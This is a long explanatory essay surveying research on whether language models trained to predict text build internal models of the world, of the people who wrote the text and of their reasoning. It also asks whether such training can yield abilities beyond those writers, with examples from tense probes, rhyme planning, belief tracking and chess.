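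*Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar et al., 2026) tested which verb tense models use after prompts such as "In 1960 there". A model should continue this prompt with "was" or "were". For later years, the model switches to "is", "are" or "will". Across 13 models that had only had their initial training, the year of this switch was on average within ten months of the end of the training data.

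In the 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2, the researchers found a single direction, at the last token of the year, that controls the predicted tense. When they replaced the activation along this direction with its value from a prompt about another year, the tense changed to match. Using the same method, they found no such direction in a network with random parameters. So the model has an internal state that distinguishes past years from later ones, and its predictions depend on that state.

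This state might still be very shallow. The researchers counted how often each tense followed "In [year] there" in samples of OLMo 2's training text. The counts alone put the switch in tense at 2020 for the first stage of training and 2024 for the second, while the network switched at 2022 and then 2024. A table of phrase counts would therefore predict the tense about as well. In early layers, exchanging the activations also worked with four-digit numbers that were not dates. The model uses the information, but it may only be associating certain numbers with certain verbs.

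### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

A poet who plans to end a line with "rabbit" chooses the earlier words to lead up to it, so a model can predict those words better if it works out the ending early. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether Claude 3.5 Haiku, the model from the line-break study, does this.

Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for the words "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before Claude wrote the second line. Suppressing the "rabbit" feature made Claude write a different line that ended in "habit". Adding a feature for "green" made it write a line that ended in "green", which doesn't rhyme. The edits changed the whole line, not only its last word, so Claude was using the planned ending to choose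 the words before it.

It may seem odd that training on one token at a time would produce this behaviour. But the probability of the next word depends on what might come later. If $e$ stands for the possible endings of the line, the ideal predictor's probability for the next word $w$ is

$$P(w) \;=\; \sum_e P(e)\,P(w \mid e)$$

Suppose a line is equally likely to end in "rabbit" or "habit", and "starving" comes next 10% of the time in lines that end in "rabbit" and 1% of the time in lines that end in "habit". The correct probability for "starving" is then 5.5%. If "starving" does appear, the probability of "rabbit" rises from 50% to 91%, and the loss on "rabbit" at the end of the line falls from 1 bit to 0.14 bits. A predictor that tracks the likely endings can therefore better predict both the words in the middle of the line and the rhyme.

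The way developers train transformers adds a second reason. When the network predicts the last word of a line, it can use activations from earlier positions, so training on that word also adjusts the computations at those positions. Training can therefore reward a network for computing something at the line break that is only useful eight words later. Gurnee and Tegmark make a similar point about place names. When a model reads the name of a town, it cannot predict which question about the town will come up later, so preparing for many of them is useful.

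Block's lookup table would contain the 5.5% without representing "rabbit", so the experiment shows something about Claude 3.5 Haiku that doesn't follow from the training objective. The experiment can't show that next-token training alone produced the planning, because Anthropic had also trained the model in other ways.

### Do models converge on one picture of reality?

If text and images depend on the same world, networks trained on either might come to represent it in the same way. Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed this in 2024 as the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, suggesting that as networks grow, their representations become more alike, even between language and image models, and approach a shared statistical model of reality. As Dalla Riva summarises the argument, three pressures push networks toward this convergence: they have to perform many tasks, they have more capacity,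 and they favour simple solutions.

Huh and colleagues gave picture captions to language models and the pictures themselves to image models, then measured how similar the two sets of activations were in structure. More capable language models matched the image models better.

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that the size of the networks can produce such a trend without any real similarity. CKA, one of the measures, compares the overall structure of two sets of activations. Its score for two unrelated networks is above zero and grows roughly with the ratio of dimensions to examples. The comparison used 1,024 pairs of pictures and captions, and some networks had eight times that many dimensions. Depth adds a second bias, because the usual method compares every layer of one network with every layer of the other and reports the best match.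 Two 12-layer networks give 144 chances of a high score by luck, and two 80-layer networks give 6,400.

To correct for both biases, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions among the pictures and repeated the procedure, including the search for the best match. They counted only the similarity that exceeded what they usually found after shuffling. Across 204 pairs of models, this correction reduced the correlation between a language model's ability and its CKA score from 0.86 to 0.45, and the corrected scores no longer rose systematically with size.

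Another measure's correlation with ability stayed near 0.85 after the correction. For each picture, the researchers found the ten nearest pictures according to the image model and the ten nearest captions according to the language model, and counted how many matched. Two unrelated networks would share about 1% of these neighbours, whatever their size. More capable models agreed more on which items are close to each other, but not on how far apart they are. Gröger and colleagues call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis and present it as a weaker version of the original hypothesis, not a refutation.

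Agreement between networks about which items are neighbours is also weak evidence that they model reality. A language model might represent two captions about dogs similarly because they share words, and an image model might represent the two pictures similarly because they share shapes. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that the hypothesis needs a stronger account of what makes an internal state about something, perhaps based on the tasks the network uses it for. The interventions on years and rhymes come closer to meeting this need, since they at least show what the state does.

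### Language models as simulators

Another way to test for a world model is to ask a language model what happens next. In 2024, *Can Language Models Serve as Text-Based World Simulators?* reported that a language model simulating text games was right at most 59.9% of the time when an action changed something important. The task required the model to track objects and their properties, which goes beyond producing plausible sentences.

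Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *From Word to World*, ran a larger test with five simulated environments: a household where an agent does tasks such as cooling a cup, a science laboratory, a set of text adventures, an online shop and a collection of software tools. Given the history so far and the agent's next action, the model had to predict the environment's reply and whether the agent had completed the task. Only exact matches counted as correct.

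The researchers tested seven commercial models, first with no examples and then with three. They also fine-tuned two small open models on tens of thousands of recorded interactions. The table compares Claude Sonnet 4.5, which did best of the seven when given no examples, with Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B after fine-tuning.

| Environment | Claude, no examples | Claude, three examples | Qwen, after fine-tuning |
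|---|---|---|---|
| Household tasks | 65% | 77% | 99.9% |
| Science laboratory | 57% | 73% | 98.6% |
| Text adventures | 18% | 49% | 70.6% |
| Online shop | 59% | 57% | 79.1% |
| Software tools | 0% | 0% | 48.9% |

The first column is the most relevant to what ordinary training teaches, but it probably understates what Claude knows about cups and refrigerators, because a correct prediction in different words counts as wrong. Adding three examples to the prompt shows the model how the environment phrases its replies, and in the text adventures this raised GPT-5's score from 9% to 44%. Dalla Riva proves that examples in a prompt can't enable a network with fixed parameters to make new distinctions, so these gains must come from distinctions the models had already learned. Fine-tuning changes the parameters and can add new distinctions.

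The last column shows that a small network can learn the rules of a simulated household almost perfectly from 40,000 recorded interactions. Like the taxi networks, it learned from data about one particular world, so its score is little evidence of what general text contains. The table has no score for Qwen before fine-tuning, so it doesn't show how much fine-tuning improved the model.

A model can score well on single steps and still be incoherent, as the taxi experiments showed, so the researchers also tested longer sequences. They had other language models act as agents in the simulation, then replayed those actions in the real environment. They divided the replays' success rate by the agents' success rate when acting directly in the real environment. With the fine-tuned Qwen as the simulator, this ratio averaged 0.96 for household tasks, 0.91 for the laboratory and 0.92 for the text adventures,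 but 0.67 for the shop. According to The Decoder's *LLMs could serve as world models for training AI agents, study finds*, the shop's ratio rose to nearly 1 when the simulation started from real observations. This suggests that the ratio had been low mainly because the simulator invented products and search results that no model could have worked out from the rules.

These results bear on a dispute about whether language models are the right starting point. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, favours an alternative, described in Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, in which one system learns from images, sound and words by predicting a compressed summary of what comes next, and a second learns from the consequences of its actions. But predicting tokens can also teach a model about consequences. *An Introduction to World Models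 for Generalist Agents* (2026) points out that a model learns to predict results from text in which results follow actions, and to predict actions from text in which actions follow situations. Li and colleagues' experiments support this for text environments, but they don't show that it would work for driving a car.

### Two answers to the question of what year it is

An accurate model of the world should also give consistent answers. Models generally match facts to the right dates, but not reliably. In *Factual Knowledge in Language Models* (2025), the best five of 18 models preferred the correctly dated version of a fact to an incorrectly dated one in 72% to 83% of comparisons. They also gave extra probability to the years in which a fact began or ended, such as the first year of a presidency. The paper's proposed explanation is that people write more about those years. If so, even an ideal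 predictor would have this bias, since it predicts what people write rather than when a fact was true.

The experiments on years found a failure that an ideal predictor would not share. Van Adrichem and colleagues compared the year implied by a model's choice of tense with the year it gives when asked. The two roughly agree after the model is fine-tuned on example answers, but they come from different mechanisms. Telling a model in the prompt that it was a different year changed the stated year in 94.6% of 351 cases, but the tense in only 1.7%. Editing the network's parameters to change the tense moved the year implied by the tense to within six years of the target in all eight edited models, but hardly changed the stated year.

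In a document dated 2035, a person would expect the words "In 2030 there" to be followed by "was", and the ideal predictor would predict the same. These models were given the date but did not use it to choose the verb. The mistake probably adds little to their training loss, since few documents begin with a false statement about the current year. The 13 models in the tense test were also fairly small, and their training data ended in 2023 or earlier, so the strongest models of 2026 may do better.

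Even if an intervention on a short prompt shows that a state works as expected, the state may work differently in a long conversation. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) describes a direction in a model's activations that, in short prompts, makes the model more likely to answer yes to any question. Pushing the activations along this direction before the model answered questions about chakras had opposite effects with an empty prompt and with a long conversation about chakras. In a similar test about consciousness, the effects were alike.

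### Which findings the ideal-predictor claim forecast

Strictly, the claim about ideal predictors implies nothing about Llama or Claude. But we can ask which of these findings we should have expected if large models predicted text almost perfectly.

| Finding | Would we expect it from a near-perfect predictor? |
|---|---|
| Predictions depend on where places are and when things happened | Yes, wherever the difference affects what people write |
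| Countries are clearer than cities | No. A perfect predictor would also have the finer detail, as far as text reveals it |
| Likely rhymes influence the words before them | Yes |
| The rhyme is present as a separate feature that researchers can swap | No. The theory doesn't specify the form |
| Single directions and neurons carry latitude or dates | No, for the same reason |
| Language and image models agree about neighbours | No. An image model has a different objective |
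| Models can simulate a household from three examples | Yes, if the examples and general text settle the rules |
| A stated date changes the model's answer but not its verbs | No. It counts against near-perfect prediction |

The theorem about causal states comes closest to predicting that models' representations will converge. It implies that two perfect predictors of the same text make the same distinctions if both use as little memory as possible, but the distances between internal states in one could still be completely different from those in the other. The agreement between language and image models is a similar kind of convergence, but those networks have different training data and objectives, so the theorem can't explain it.

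## Do language models represent the people who wrote the text?

Text depends on its writer as well as on the world it describes. Sutskever thought that a network could deduce people's thoughts, feelings and ideas from next-token prediction, and this claim needs evidence separate from any evidence that models represent the world. A model could have internal states that track who the writer is, such as their age or home town. It could also track what the writer believes and wants, or reproduce how the writer gets from one thought to the next. A model may have one of these abilities without the others. For example, it might infer from a local expression that a commenter is from Melbourne but still predict their arguments badly.

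### Beliefs and goals as latent states

Jacob Andreas, a computer scientist at MIT, turned the claim about minds into something researchers can test. Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, starts from a simple account of where text comes from. A person has beliefs $B$ about the state of the world and desires $D$ about how it should be. From these the person forms an intention $I$ to communicate something, and carries it out with an utterance $U$. The probability of an utterance, over everybody who might have produced it, is

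$$P(U) \;=\; \sum_{B,D,I} P(B,D)\,P(I \mid B,D)\,P(U \mid I)$$

A language model trains on many samples of $U$, but its training data does not include the latent states $B$, $D$ and $I$. Andreas claims that current models sometimes infer approximate, partial representations of these states while predicting the next word, and that these representations influence the models' predictions the way a person's beliefs and aims influence what the person says.

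He attributes these beliefs to whichever author the model is predicting, not to the model as a whole. People contradict each other, so there's no reason to expect a model trained on all their writing to have one consistent set of opinions. Hardly anyone thinks rutabagas are sentient, but to continue the text "The best evidence that rutabagas are sentient is that", a good predictor has to work out what else someone who believes this would think.

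Andreas tested the idea on an artificial encyclopedia. Some of its authors believe a set of propositions A, some believe a different set B, and some believe everything in both sets, contradictions included. Each article consists of ten propositions that its author believes. He trained a small recurrent network on 10,000 articles without labelling the authors. The trained network generated articles of which 31% fitted an A author, 33% a B author and 36% only an author who believes both sets. These proportions are close to those in the data, where the three types of author had equal shares.

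A linear probe on the activations at the fifth token identified the type of author 98% of the time, which may be close to the best possible accuracy. If each token is one proposition and the two sets don't overlap, an author who believes everything has a 1 in 16 chance of opening with five propositions from the same set. No reader could then tell that author from one who believes only that set, and this alone limits accuracy to about 98%. Andreas also started the network from the average activations of A articles, and 89% of the time it wrote as an A author would.

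### Averaging over possible authors

Some writers on AI doubt that language models do much to represent individual authors. They think predicting text mostly means averaging over the many people who might have written it, weighted by how likely each one is to be writing on the topic. A model would then resemble a crowd more than a person, and would imitate an individual only when the prompt makes clear who is writing.

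The ideal predictor averages over possible authors, but it updates the weight on each author after every word, using the rule for updating belief states. Suppose two columnists write the same number of unsigned articles. One chooses "while" over "whilst" 80% of the time, and the other chooses "whilst" 80% of the time. Each "while" in an article multiplies the odds in favour of the first columnist by four, and each "whilst" divides them by four.

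| Choices so far | Chance that the "while" columnist wrote it | Chance that the next choice is "while" |
|---|---|---|
| (none) | 50% | 50% |
| while | 80% | 68% |
| while, while | 94% | 76% |
| while, while, while | 98% | 79% |
| while, while, whilst | 80% | 68% |

The averaging view describes the forecast exactly at the start but badly after three words, because by then nearly all the weight is on one person. A predictor that stuck to the average would have a loss of 1 bit on every choice, compared with 0.72 bits for one that knew the columnist, a difference of 28 bits over a hundred choices. The ideal predictor's extra loss compared with knowing the columnist never adds up to more than 1 bit, which is its initial uncertainty between two equally likely people.

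A network needs very little of a model of a person to sharpen its predictions in this way, since it could do nearly as well by repeating whichever word the article had favoured so far. Inferring something about the author helps more when one clue changes the forecast for something quite different. For example, "whilst" suggests a British author, which raises the chance of "colour" and of a complaint about the trains. In Andreas's encyclopedia, one proposition from set A makes all the others in that set more likely.

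The author hardly matters for predicting many tokens, such as the "of" in "Nairobi, the capital of Kenya", so averaging over possible authors loses no accuracy there. The view that models average over authors could therefore be right about most of a model's predictions and wrong about those that depend on who is writing.

### Inferring who the author is

A model can tailor its predictions to an author only if the text contains clues about who is writing and the model can detect them. Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Memorization*, collected 520 public Reddit profiles containing 5,814 comments and asked nine language models to infer eight attributes, such as age, sex, income and place of birth. One commenter complained of getting stuck at an intersection "waiting for a hook turn". GPT-4 answered Melbourne, a city known for this manoeuvre. A predictor that made the same inference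 could give more probability to "tram" a few sentences later.

The best model named the right attribute about 85% of the time and had it among its top three guesses about 95% of the time. The researchers labelled the profiles themselves by reading the comments and, for hard cases, searching the web, so these figures measure agreement with careful readers rather than with the facts. The researchers could also see which forum each comment came from, while the models could not. Removing personal details from the comments with software didn't prevent the inferences, because the models also relied on regional slang and other subtle clues. *Language Models Model Us* reports that GPT-3.5-turbo could also infer demographic facts about people from their essays alone.

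By 2026, researchers had moved from inferring writers' attributes to identifying writers by name. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) studied 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked their real identities in their profiles. They removed the links and other direct identifiers, then gave a description of each user to a language model that could search the web. The model named 226 users correctly, named 25 wrongly and declined to answer for most of the rest. Because these users had been open about their identities, they were probably easier to identify than most pseudonymous users.

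Lermen and colleagues say that the clues are the same ones a skilled investigator would notice, and that the main change is in cost. They cite Latanya Sweeney's finding that three ordinary facts, a person's zip code, birth date and gender, are enough to single out 87% of the US population.

These studies support a premise of the argument about prediction, that text gives evidence about its writer. They are weaker evidence about what a network does while it predicts. In each study, researchers asked the model a direct question about the author, and in the Hacker News experiment they also gave it web searches and many steps of reasoning. A network might be able to answer such a question without using the answer to predict the next word. The author's name itself seldom helps a predictor unless it has learned about that person from other texts.

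### A chatbot's picture of its user

Researchers have to look inside the network to find out whether the information affects ordinary output. They have mostly done this with chatbots, where one of the two writers is the user. *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024) describes a display beside a chat window that shows the model's current estimates of the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status, with a confidence percentage for each. A user can set the gender to male, for example, and the chatbot writes a new answer for a man.

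Garg compared the probes with predictions from simple features of the input and found that the wording of the conversations alone predicts these attributes almost as well as the probes do. So the probes' scores can't show whether the network has computed a representation of its user, because the wording already predicts the attributes so well that no probe could score much higher.

In *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) tried to isolate a state that a network both forms and uses. They defined a model's "belief" about a user as the probabilities it assigns to the answers to a multiple-choice question, such as one about the user's level of education, after reading a conversation. They did not check these beliefs against real users because they were studying the model's estimate, whether or not it was correct.

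Researchers ran two copies of the same model with fixed parameters. One copy read a conversation with a user, while the other saw only a question about that user. A narrow channel compressed the first copy's activations into 128 numbers and added the result to the second copy's activations. The researchers trained only the channel, until the second copy answered as if it had read the conversation. The 128 numbers therefore contain enough information to reproduce most of the model's answers about its user.

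Next they edited those numbers, for instance by moving them from values typical of users the model took to be men towards values typical of users it took to be women. In Llama-3.1-8B, this changed the targeted answer in 78% of cases. The same kind of edit to the uncompressed activations changed it in 21% of cases, and a push in a random direction changed it in 13%. Editing the numbers also worked better than editing the uncompressed activations in the other two models, but by smaller margins of 23 percentage points in OLMo-3-7B and 13 in Qwen3-8B.

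The 78% is partly due to the researchers training the channel to change the answers to these questions. Its effects on other output are better evidence that the state matters. When they changed the model's estimate of the user's intentions, the model changed whether it refused the same harmful request. Editing its estimate of the user's attributes could also change the protagonist of a story or the film the model recommended.

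The edits were not very precise. In Llama, they also changed answers about the twelve untargeted attributes 37% of the time. Some of this spread is reasonable, because anyone who revises a guess about a person's education will probably revise their guess about the person's income too. But at 37%, the edit looks more like swapping one kind of user for another than changing a single fact.

The same study found that a network can represent a stated fact differently from an inferred one. Probes trained on prompts with explicit cues about the user scored 0.99 on similar prompts, where 1 is perfect, but only 0.43 on natural conversations with Llama. Earlier studies that planted such cues may therefore have measured how the network stores a cue, which is simpler than how it forms an impression of somebody. All three models had also been trained further as chatbots, so the results don't show that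 training on text prediction alone would lead a model to represent the user.

### What a writer or a character believes

As evidence about beliefs, Andreas cites a 2021 experiment he did with Belinda Li and Maxwell Nye. They gave language models accounts of simple laboratory procedures and text adventures, and linear probes recovered the state of the objects with up to 97% accuracy, even when the text only implied it. When the researchers edited the activations to represent a full beaker as empty, the models never then described pouring it out.

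The beaker experiment can't show whether a language model represents the writer's beliefs about the beaker or the beaker itself, because the writer knows what is in it. To separate the two, we need texts where somebody is wrong or ignorant about the facts.

Stephanie Lin and colleagues wrote questions, some about urban legends, to which the most common answer on the internet is false. With a neutral prompt, the larger models gave more false answers than the smaller ones, as we would expect if they were better at predicting what people write. Andreas reports that when the prompt instead attributed the answers to a careful Professor Smith, the share of true answers rose from about 38% to 58%. A prompt full of conspiracy theories pushed it below 20%.

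If the models average over possible authors, the professor's name gives more weight to authors who know the subject and mean to inform. The models must therefore have had information that the neutral prompt didn't bring out. But the professor prompt also described the aim of answering truthfully, and the models may have responded to that without inferring anything about an author. The models, which predate ChatGPT, still got 42% of the questions wrong.

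Psychologists call the ability to work out other people's mental states theory of mind. They usually use stories about characters to study beliefs that differ from the facts. In the Sally-Anne test, which Simon Baron-Cohen and colleagues published in 1985, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves. While she is gone, Anne moves it to a box. A child who says that Sally will look in the box has reported where the marble is and ignored what Sally knows. Novels are full of such situations, and a predictor that confuses what a character believes with what is true will put too much probability on words like "box".

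By 2025, researchers had tried many tests of this kind on language models and disagreed about the results. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) lists Michal Kosinski among those who found that models can solve some of the tasks, and Tomer Ullman and Melanie Sclar among those who found shortcomings. Ullman altered a standard story about a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate". He made the bag transparent, so the character could see the popcorn, but GPT-3.5 still answered that the character believed the bag contained chocolate.

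GPT-3.5 is several generations old, so its mistake is weak evidence about the models of 2026, but the worry about method still applies to them. Versions of the Sally-Anne story appear all over the internet, so a network that has learned how such stories usually end can pass without tracking anyone's belief. A failed test is also ambiguous, because a network can have a sound internal representation and still produce unreliable output, as the taxi networks did.

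### How Llama keeps track of who knows what

Prakash and colleagues therefore looked for the mechanism. They wrote short stories from templates, in which two characters each fill an opaque container. Bob might fill a bottle with beer, and then Carla might fill a cup with coffee. The researchers asked the model what one character believes a container holds. The correct answer is "unknown" if that character couldn't have seen it being filled. They mostly analyzed Meta's Llama-3-70B-Instruct.

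The network numbers characters, objects and drinks separately, in the order they appear. Bob is the first character, the bottle the first object and beer the first drink. At the word "beer", it stores the character's and object's numbers alongside the drink's. When asked about Carla and the cup, the network uses their numbers to find the matching drink, which it first represents as "the second drink". It retrieves the word "coffee" in a later step.

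The researchers tested this account with a second story in which Carla comes first and fills her cup with tea, so that the right answer is the first drink. They copied activations from the last token of that story into the same position in the original one. Copying from the layers after the 56th made the model answer "tea", because by then the network has retrieved the word. Copying from layers 34 to 52 made it answer "beer", which is the first drink in the original story but not the correct answer to either story. This makes sense only if those layers hold the instruction "the first drink", which the network then applied to the original story.

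Other sentences said whether one character could see the other. If Bob can see Carla, the right answer about what he thinks is in the cup changes from "unknown" to "coffee". When the researchers replaced the activations from a sentence saying he can't see her with those from a sentence saying he can, the model's answer changed in the same way. So the network represents what Bob knows separately from what is true in the story, and its answers depend on the difference.

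The mechanism tracks who did what and who could see it, which is enough when people believe exactly what they have witnessed. It would not cover a character who forgets, suspects or lies. The main stories also test ignorance more than false belief, since a character who misses an action has no belief about it. The mechanism also appeared in a separate collection of stories, but the main experiments used only 80 examples that the model had answered correctly, so the results explain how the model succeeds but not why models fail.

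Bob is also a character in the story, not its author. The author knows what is in every container, so this is evidence about the minds that a text describes. The best evidence of this kind about the mind that wrote the text is still Andreas's small encyclopedia and the neuron that tracked whether a reviewer liked the product.

### Predicting how somebody reasons

Suppose a school worksheet contains the line 41 − 18 = 37. The pupil seems to have subtracted the smaller digit from the larger in each column. On the next line, 52 − 17, the same habit gives 45 instead of the correct 35. A predictor that represents only the rules of arithmetic puts its probability on 35, while one that has inferred the pupil's habit puts most of it on 45. To lower its loss here, a network has to represent the pupil's habitual error as well as the pupil's age or school.

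A predictor could reproduce the pupil's error in two ways. Yudkowsky compares a predictor to an actress who works out which errors a character would make and plays them, without being prone to those errors herself. In the comments on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, the AI researcher Jan Kulveit thought that trying to predict random errors, like trying to predict made-up words such as "mongo", would waste a network's limited capacity. For systematic errors, he suggested that the simplest method is often to run the process that produced them. On the worksheet, that would mean subtracting the wrong way round, as the pupil did. Both methods give 45, so the loss can't distinguish them.

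Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had worked at OpenAI, raised a broader version of this question in the same discussion. He agreed that GPT is best thought of as a predictor, but he asked whether a model does its most useful thinking "in order to predict what a human would say" or by predicting what a human would say. In the first case, the model has abilities of its own and uses them to predict people. In the second, it has learned which steps people take when they think, and it gets good answers by producing those steps, which work for the model for the same reasons they work for people.

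To tell these apart, he proposed comparing two forecasts of a news event whose outcome the model doesn't know, such as whether a central bank will raise interest rates. For the first, the model predicts the outcome directly. For the second, it predicts what a person would write while thinking the question through step by step, and the person's conclusion is the forecast. If the second forecast is better, a significant part of the model's ability depends on predicting human reasoning.

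Christiano expected direct forecasting to work better on some tasks and following human steps to work better on others. A direct forecast can draw on much tacit knowledge about news stories that no person has. He thought following human steps was the most useful way to apply models to most economically valuable work. He agreed with Yudkowsky that "figure out who to simulate, then simulate them" is probably a poor description of what GPT does, even if much of its ability comes from copying human thought processes.

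A network does a fixed amount of computation for each token, so a model that writes two hundred tokens of reasoning does two hundred times as much computation before it answers. That extra computation might make its forecasts better than direct ones, whether or not the steps resemble human reasoning. A fairer test would give the direct forecast the same extra computation, without any human-like text to work through. It would also use models that have had only their initial training, since developers now use reinforcement learning to teach chatbots to reason at length.

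The answer may also change as models improve. Christiano thought a perfect predictor would gain only a tiny amount of extra computation from working through a person's steps, because it could already do the thinking that prediction requires. He expected AI to transform the world well before any system came close to that limit, so he thought it was a question to answer by experiment.

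## Can learning to predict people's text make a model more capable than those people?

Whether a network that keeps getting better at predicting human text can become more capable than the people who wrote it depends partly on what the objective rewards, which the no-ceiling claim addresses. It also depends on which abilities the network gains in training and which of those its output reveals.

### The dispute over "harder than being an actual human"

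Yudkowsky wrote in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* that it is "naked mathematical truth" that GPTs are trained on a harder task than being an actual human. Jan Kulveit objected the next day. He agreed that nothing in the task stops a network at the human level, but he thought the comparison made no sense. Human brains also learn partly by predicting what the senses will register next, and that task has no upper limit either. He gave the example of a friend who had analysed data from the Large Hadron Collider for the paper that reported the Higgs boson, which he argued requires a brain to have a predictive model of enormous numbers of particle collisions. In his view, people and GPTs differ in the data they receive and the limits on their computation, and we learn very little about a system from the difficulty of the task it attempts. For example, some people try to predict lottery numbers,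 and we learn almost nothing about their minds from how hard that is.

Yudkowsky replied that he meant human abilities are not enough to solve GPT's task, and that he was not comparing perfect performance of the two tasks. He was answering people who think that a network trained on human text can't become smarter than the people who wrote it. Another commenter had heard this view from skilled Google engineers, who changed their minds after hearing the example of predicting a text from its hash. Reviewers later argued about whether the post's wording supports this more modest reading, but they did not dispute that the objective keeps rewarding skill beyond the human level.

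Christiano explained why a task's difficulty can still be a poor guide to the ability of a system trained on it. He imagined a game of rock-paper-scissors in which you see an encrypted version of your opponent's move in advance. Perfect play requires breaking the encryption, so in one sense the game is harder than proving Fermat's last theorem. But a player who picks at random wins a third of the time, and if a trained system does no better, the difficulty of perfect play is no reason to be impressed by it. Christiano guessed that reaching GPT-4's actual loss is probably much easier than matching people at the things they do.

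The no-ceiling claim therefore survives this dispute, in a form that says nothing about how far any network will get.

### What a perfect predictor would answer

Sceptics raise a different objection about the end point of training. As a network gets better at predicting web text, it gets closer to the distribution of that text. If the text contains no superhuman work, they argue, a perfect copy of the distribution won't produce any.

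Their example is a prompt that reads "The solution to alignment is", where alignment means getting AI systems to do what people intend. Suppose a network had somehow worked out a correct solution. The better it predicted text, the less likely it would be to write that solution, because nobody has solved the problem, and in existing text these words come before a proposal that fails, a joke, or a remark that the problem is still open. Giving the correct solution a probability of 10% would leave 10% less for the continuations that people write, and would raise the network's loss on each such passage by about 0.15 bits.

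A cleverer prompt doesn't obviously help. If the prompt says that the year is 2050 and that what follows comes from a textbook on how researchers solved alignment, a good predictor will infer that the passage was written today, as fiction or in a discussion of how to prompt language models. Fine-tuning a model on questions and answers makes it predict what a particular kind of answerer would say, but that answerer doesn't know how to solve alignment either.

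On this view, getting better at predicting text early in training also makes a network's answers more accurate, because most of what people write about everyday matters is roughly right. Beyond some point this stops, because the network improves mainly by learning exactly how people go wrong. Sceptics compare this to a child who learns the rule for the past tense and says "goed", then learns the exception. A network might likewise generalise to better answers than its text contains, then lose them as it fits the text more closely.

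The argument is right about the alignment prompt, but it doesn't apply to every kind of text. In Yudkowsky's examples of prime products and experimental results, the writers got the answer easily, by multiplying the primes or running the experiment. In such text the true answer is also the likely continuation, so a perfect predictor would give it even when no person could have worked it out from the preceding text. Asked to continue the methods section of an experiment that nobody has run, it would give the best forecast of the results that the evidence allows. Its output would therefore exceed human ability wherever people record answers that they got easily but that are hard to infer from the preceding text. Nobody has found an easy way to get the solution to alignment, so there is no such text about it to predict.

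News is similar, since reporters learn what happened by waiting. Researchers can test how well networks predict later events by training them only on old text. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) tested several such models on 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025. Their loss began to rise around the date their training text ended, and it was higher for events after that. Any predictor would show some of this rise, because nobody in 1913 could have inferred the names of later politicians. The experiment can't separate that part of the rise from the part a better predictor could have avoided.

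### Outplaying the players in the training data

A commenter on Yudkowsky's post, titotal, asked how good at chess a future GPT would be if its training text included every game between humans and no games by computers. The commenter thought it would learn to model Magnus Carlsen at his best but would still lose badly to Stockfish, a program designed to win.

In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) ran a version of this experiment with weak players. They trained three transformers, each with 50 million parameters, on games from the chess server lichess.org. One saw only games by players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300, and the third up to 1500. The networks received the moves and the result of each game, but no ratings, rules or board. Each then played 300 games against Stockfish at three strengths, and lost any game in which it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts.

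The first two networks reached a rating of around 1500, well above every player in their data. A player rated 450 points above an opponent should score about 93% against them. The third network did not surpass the players in its data.

These results depend on how the researchers chose moves from the networks' probabilities. Sampling at a temperature of 1 means drawing a move with exactly the probability the network gives it. Lower temperatures favour the likeliest moves, and at 0.001, the setting that produced the high ratings, the network almost always plays its first choice. Zhang and colleagues prove that a perfect predictor can't beat its best player without such a change. They assume that $k$ players contribute equally to every position, so the predictor's probability for each move is the average of theirs. If $R$ is the average quality of the moves chosen, then

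$$R(\text{predictor}) \;=\; \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} R(\text{player}_i) \;\le\; \max_i R(\text{player}_i)$$

Suppose that in some chess position 60% of players find the right move, and the rest are split evenly between four different blunders. A predictor that copies these frequencies plays the right move 60% of the time. At a temperature of 0.5, which squares the probabilities and rescales them, it does so 90% of the time, and at 0.001 practically always. Low temperature works like a majority vote, so it removes errors that differ from player to player. But if 60% of players make the same blunder, a predictor at low temperature makes it practically every time.

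Zhang and colleagues think this explains the third network's results. Players rated up to 1500 chose less varied moves than weaker players, at least in the common positions the researchers could count. Random slips may account for the difference between a player rated 1000 and one rated 1500, but not for the difference between 1500 and 2000. Low temperature raised the first network's estimated chance of winning by about 2 percentage points on average, but the gains were concentrated, with some positions improving by more than 5 points. It also raised how often the network's move matched Stockfish's first choice, from 22.6% to 29.6%.

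The researchers add that the effect is the removal of errors, and they do not claim to have evidence that a model can find solutions beyond human experts. The experiment also supports the sceptics on one point, because the improvement came from using the predictor in a way that departs from its predicted distribution, not from prediction itself.

### Other ways to surpass the sources

The proof about average players doesn't apply when people write more about some subjects than others, as they usually do. For example, a lawyer and a cryptographer might each be right 90% of the time on their own subject and 50% of the time on the other's, so each is right 70% of the time on an even mix of questions. If each writes 90% of the text on their own subject, a predictor that copies the text faithfully is right on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 86% of the same mix. It beats both people overall without any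 change of temperature, although each is still better than the predictor on their own subject.

Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, call this skill selection. They prove a general condition for it with two experts, which is that the expert who knows more about a question must, on average, also be more likely to write about it. They distinguish skill selection from skill denoising, which is the majority vote, and from skill generalization, in which a model combines what different people know to answer a question that none of them could.

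Researchers tested these ideas by fine-tuning GPT-2 on paragraphs about fictional people and places. Simulated experts wrote the paragraphs, and each expert believed some facts and some falsehoods. With 100 experts who each had 20% of the facts right, the network answered more than 80% of questions correctly at a temperature of zero. This is because about twenty experts agree on each true answer, while the other eighty scatter over many false ones. At a temperature of 1, the network's accuracy stayed close to the experts' own 20%. The researchers designed the experts' errors to be independent, and they point out that real non-experts often share the same misconceptions.

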